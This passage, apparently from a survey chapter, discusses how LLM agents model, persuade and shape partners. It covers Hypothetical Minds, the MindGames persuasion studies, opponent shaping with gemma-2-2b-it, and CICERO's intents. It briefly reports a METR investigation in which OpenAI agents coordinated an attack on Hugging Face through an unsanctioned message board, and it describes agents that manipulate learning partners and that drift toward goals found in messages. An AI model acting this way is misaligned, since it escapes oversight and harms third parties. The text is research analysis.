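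*Hypothetical Minds*, an agent by Cross and colleagues, uses such a history to test its guesses. As Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, describe it, the agent goes through a loop:

1. **Propose.** The language model reads a record of past encounters and writes down a hypothesis about the partner, such as "always plays rock". It also sees its best earlier hypotheses, so that it can improve on them.
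2. **Predict.** For each of the best hypotheses, the model predicts what the partner will do next.
3. **Score.** The program compares the predictions with what the partner did and adjusts the value of each hypothesis.
4. **Act.** The model writes a plan that suits the best hypothesis and breaks it down into steps, which an ordinary program carries out.

The score $V$ of a hypothesis changes after each prediction by the rule

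$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Once $V$ reaches 0.7, the agent treats the hypothesis as confirmed. A hypothesis that starts at 0 rises to 0.3, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so it needs four correct predictions in a row. It can lose this status much faster. Even from a value of 1, a single mistake brings it down to 0.4, and it then needs two more correct predictions to recover.

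This loop resembles inverse planning, but the designer does not have to list the partner's possible goals beforehand. In the heavy-door example, the model could come up with the charging point itself. But the agent can be slow and expensive. With OpenAI's GPT-4, an episode of 1,000 steps took about 45 minutes and cost about \$10.

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios with partners whose strategies were not in its instructions. The table shows the average reward over five episodes for some of these scenarios. Rewards in different games are not comparable.

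| Game and partner | Hypothetical Minds | Best other language-model agent | Best agent trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, skilled partner | 628.3 | 402.9 | 244.0 |
| Cooking, semi-skilled partner | 498.8 | 455.6 | 86.0 |
| Cooking, unhelpful partner | 426.8 | 398.1 | 62.0 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, always rock | 50.5 | 17.9 | 1.2 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, beats the agent's last move | 23.2 | 21.1 | 0.5 |
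| Prisoner's dilemma, always cooperates | 78.7 | 87.2 | 102.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 37.4 |

In the kitchen, testing hypotheses made the clearest difference with a skilled partner. With an unhelpful one, the agent has to do the work itself anyway, and its lead over the next-best agent could have been due to chance. So could its lead when facing the opponent that always plays whatever would have beaten the agent's last move. The agent's own choices determine what this opponent does. If the agent plays rock, the opponent will play paper next, so the agent should follow with scissors.

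Hypothetical Minds did less well overall in the prisoner's dilemma. Players have to walk around a map and collect resources before they can cooperate or defect, and the GPT-4 agent often crossed the whole map for resources it could have collected nearby. An agent trained by reinforcement learning scored highest across the ten scenarios, though Hypothetical Minds did best against tit-for-tat. When partners began by defecting, Hypothetical Minds defected too, which made some of them switch to tit-for-tat, and it then cooperated with those that switched.

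GPT-4 did much better in this role than the older GPT-3.5 or Meta's Llama 3. The scoring step, a few lines of ordinary code that compared the model's guesses with the facts, improved its performance. When Cross and colleagues removed this step, GPT-4 still sometimes found the right hypothesis by reasoning alone, but not reliably.

### Working out what the partner needs to hear

Hypothetical Minds can only watch its partner. An agent that can talk to its partner can ask what the partner knows and wants, and then choose what to tell it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this with a game called MindGames. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for understanding behaviour through beliefs and desires.)

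In the game, a persuader in the helper's position has to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. The target knows only some of the proposals' effects. In an example about AI policy, the persuader wants proposal A, while the target prefers C at first. The target values fast development, safety and public trust. If it learns that A would speed up development and that C would reduce safety, it switches to A. But if it also learns that B would speed up development and increase public trust, it chooses B. The persuader therefore has to reveal the facts about A and C and withhold others, and it is not allowed to lie.

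The target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the best proposal for itself given what it knew. The persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences in one condition, but in the other they were hidden and it had to ask. Only the second condition required the persuader to build a model of its partner. Revealing facts at random succeeds at most about 7.5% of the time.

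When everything was visible, including the target's mind, OpenAI's o1-preview persuaded the target in 78% of games, compared with 22% for the 124 human participants. When the target's mind was hidden, people succeeded in 29% of games, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 also did badly in the hidden condition. On their first turn, people typically asked questions, whereas o1-preview gave away more than two facts.

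o1-preview was able to use the answers once it had them. In a version that made it choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it succeeded in 80% of 20 games. With a complete example of a successful game in its context, it succeeded in 60%. A hint that it might want to ask about preferences did not help. So the model's main weakness seems to have been in noticing that it needed to find something out, and less in predicting how the target would react.

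A follow-up by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, used OpenAI's o3 and added two kinds of human target. Some played a role with preferences the researchers had assigned, and others followed their own views.

| Target | Persuader | Success, mind hidden | Success, mind visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
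| People playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own views | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own views | o3 | 43% | 94% |

o3 did no better than chance against the program when it had to find out what the target wanted, yet it persuaded people at least as often as other people did. In the hidden condition with role-players, it asked an average of only 0.4 questions a game. From the same information, the program would have chosen o3's proposal in just 2% of those games.

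People differed from the program in several ways that helped o3. They may have mentioned what they cared about without a prompt, and when two proposals looked equally good, they could choose the one the persuader was promoting, while the program stuck to its first choice. This never left the role-players with a worse proposal than the program would have chosen. Targets who followed their own views could also change what they valued, and Moore and colleagues think this probably happened.

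The results with human targets are less certain than those with the program. The researchers left out more than half of the games with people who followed their own views, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the preferences inferred from a survey. This left 23 games for o3 in the hidden condition and 18 in the other. Moore and colleagues accept that o3 may have failed with the program because it planned poorly over several steps or because the target was so uncooperative, rather than because it lacked an understanding of minds. o3 dates from April 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of what the newest models can do.

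The game shows that having a model of a partner, building one and influencing the partner are separate abilities. An anticipatory planner like the Turin group's needs the first two. o3 influenced people without showing much sign of building a model of them, apparently by giving them a lot of information and letting them pick out what mattered. That approach would work at the heavy door if the partner were willing to say what it needed, but a silent partner could easily get the wrong help.

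### Influence, drift and adopted goals

An agent can also influence its partner through the partner's training. LOLA does this by calculating the partner's next learning step, which is impractical with a language model. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) developed a method that needs only the record of play. They used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, in repeated two-player games.

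One copy was an ordinary learner. It saw the last round and updated its weights after every 20 rounds to increase its own reward. The other copy, the shaper, also saw a running count of earlier outcomes. It updated its weights only after its partner had made five updates, so it could find out which behaviour led the partner to learn something useful to the shaper.

Two ordinary learners ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper steered its partner into a pattern it could exploit, both in this game and in two other competitive games. In two games where cooperation benefited both players, it led its partner to cooperate. The agents answered with a single word or letter and wrote no reasoning, so an agent can learn to shape others without stating a prediction about them. The method requires a partner that keeps learning, which rules out models with fixed weights.

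In the exploitative games, the learner came to serve the shaper's interests without adopting the shaper's goal, because it was still learning only from its own reward. A language-model agent, however, could adopt another agent's goal in Castelfranchi's sense just by reading a message.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face through an unsanctioned message board. They carried out the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents' coordination suggests that many agents can come to pursue a common goal that nobody assigned to them.

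Agents can share a goal without having adopted it from one another. Several copies of the same model working on the same task may each discover the same shortcut. An agent may also find a goal in a message and pursue it as if it came from its own instructions, without considering who wanted it, which is better described as *drift*. The difference between adoption and drift matters to anyone trying to stop the agents, because an agent that has adopted a partner's goal should give it up when the partner does, while one that has drifted may not.

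An experiment could separate these cases. Suppose a repair robot with a parcel to deliver opens the heavy door in 5 of 100 runs without any message, and in 60 of 100 runs after the delivery robot has asked. The experimenter then adds a second message, in which the delivery robot says it no longer needs to get through. If the figure falls back to about 5, the repair robot was responding to the delivery robot's wish. If it stays near 60, the repair robot has adopted the goal but no longer takes account of the reason for it.

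The same set-up could test for weak adoption if opening the door took 3 minutes in some runs and 300 in others. A robot that considers the request before committing itself should refuse more often when the task takes 300 minutes, whereas one that treats every request as an instruction would open the door in both cases. Like the robot in an assistance game, the second robot would not be deciding whether to help.

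### Whether a stated plan is an intention

A language model's statement "I will open the door" is weak evidence that it intends to do so. The model has learned from texts in which people announce plans, so it can announce a plan whether or not the plan will influence what it does later. Bratman's account suggests checking whether the plan lasts, whether it rules out other options and, if the intention depends on a reason, whether it ends when that reason no longer holds.

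By these standards, CICERO's "intents" are not really intentions. CICERO recomputes them every time it sends or receives a message and plays the latest version at the end of the turn. It drops a plan as soon as the reason for it disappears, but also when something slightly better comes up. Bratman and colleagues designed intentions to prevent the second kind of change.

What CICERO has said does affect its choice a little. It picks the action with the highest value of

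$$u(a)+\lambda\ln\tau(a),\qquad\lambda=0.003$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected value of the action and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human player would take it after the same conversation. Suppose CICERO has promised a move that people would then make 90% of the time, while they would make a certain rival move only 1% of the time. The promised move gets an advantage of $0.003\times\ln 90$, or about 0.0135. CICERO breaks its word if the rival move is better by more than this. It uses a larger $\lambda$ when it predicts the other players, so it expects them to stick to what the conversation suggests more closely than it does itself.

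Hypothetical Minds comes closer to having intentions. While a hypothesis is confirmed, the agent bases its plans on it and stops looking for alternatives. This reduces calls to the language model from eight to two at each planning step, and saving effort was one of Bratman and colleagues' main reasons for giving agents intentions. The agent's plan also looks much like an intention relative to a reason, because one failed prediction makes the agent reconsider. For example, if it plays paper because it has hypothesized that its partner always plays rock, it will reconsider when the partner plays scissors.

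However, the agent keeps a belief about its partner rather than a plan, and writes new plans from that belief. This persistence also comes from the surrounding program, which stores the score and applies the threshold. Without that program, only the text in its context could keep GPT-4 to a strategy. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the whole agent has an intention than whether the language model does.

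The shaper in the repeated games has the opposite problem. Its strategy is stored in its weights and will outlast any conversation, but the weights do not record why the strategy was good. If the partner stopped learning, the shaper would have nothing left to shape. It could respond to this change only through the counts of past outcomes in its prompt, and it might keep using the same strategy.

A test of persistence in a language-model robot at the heavy door has to rule out the possibility that the robot would have opened the door anyway. The experimenter could make opening the door and driving on equally attractive, let the robot choose, and then offer it the same choice later in the run, with the same facts. If robots that first chose the door choose it again 90% of the time, and robots that first chose to drive on switch to the door only 10% of the time, the earlier choice affects the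 later one in a way the facts do not explain.

The next step would be to offer each robot a task that conflicts with its plan, such as immediately collecting a second parcel from another floor. A robot with an intention should turn down a slightly better offer without much deliberation but reconsider its plan for a much better one. The test also needs an offer that fits the plan, because a robot that refused every offer would pass the first part without understanding the conflict.

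A robot that passed both tests might still only be keeping its text consistent. Once it has written "I will open the door", further sentences about opening the door become more likely than sentences about the lift. The experimenter can check for this by removing the reason for the plan. If the delivery robot announces that it has found another way round, a robot that only keeps its text consistent would tend to continue to the door, while one that intends to open the door because its partner needs it open should return to its parcel. The second robot should also ignore equally prominent news that is irrelevant to the plan, such as that the lift has a new carpet.
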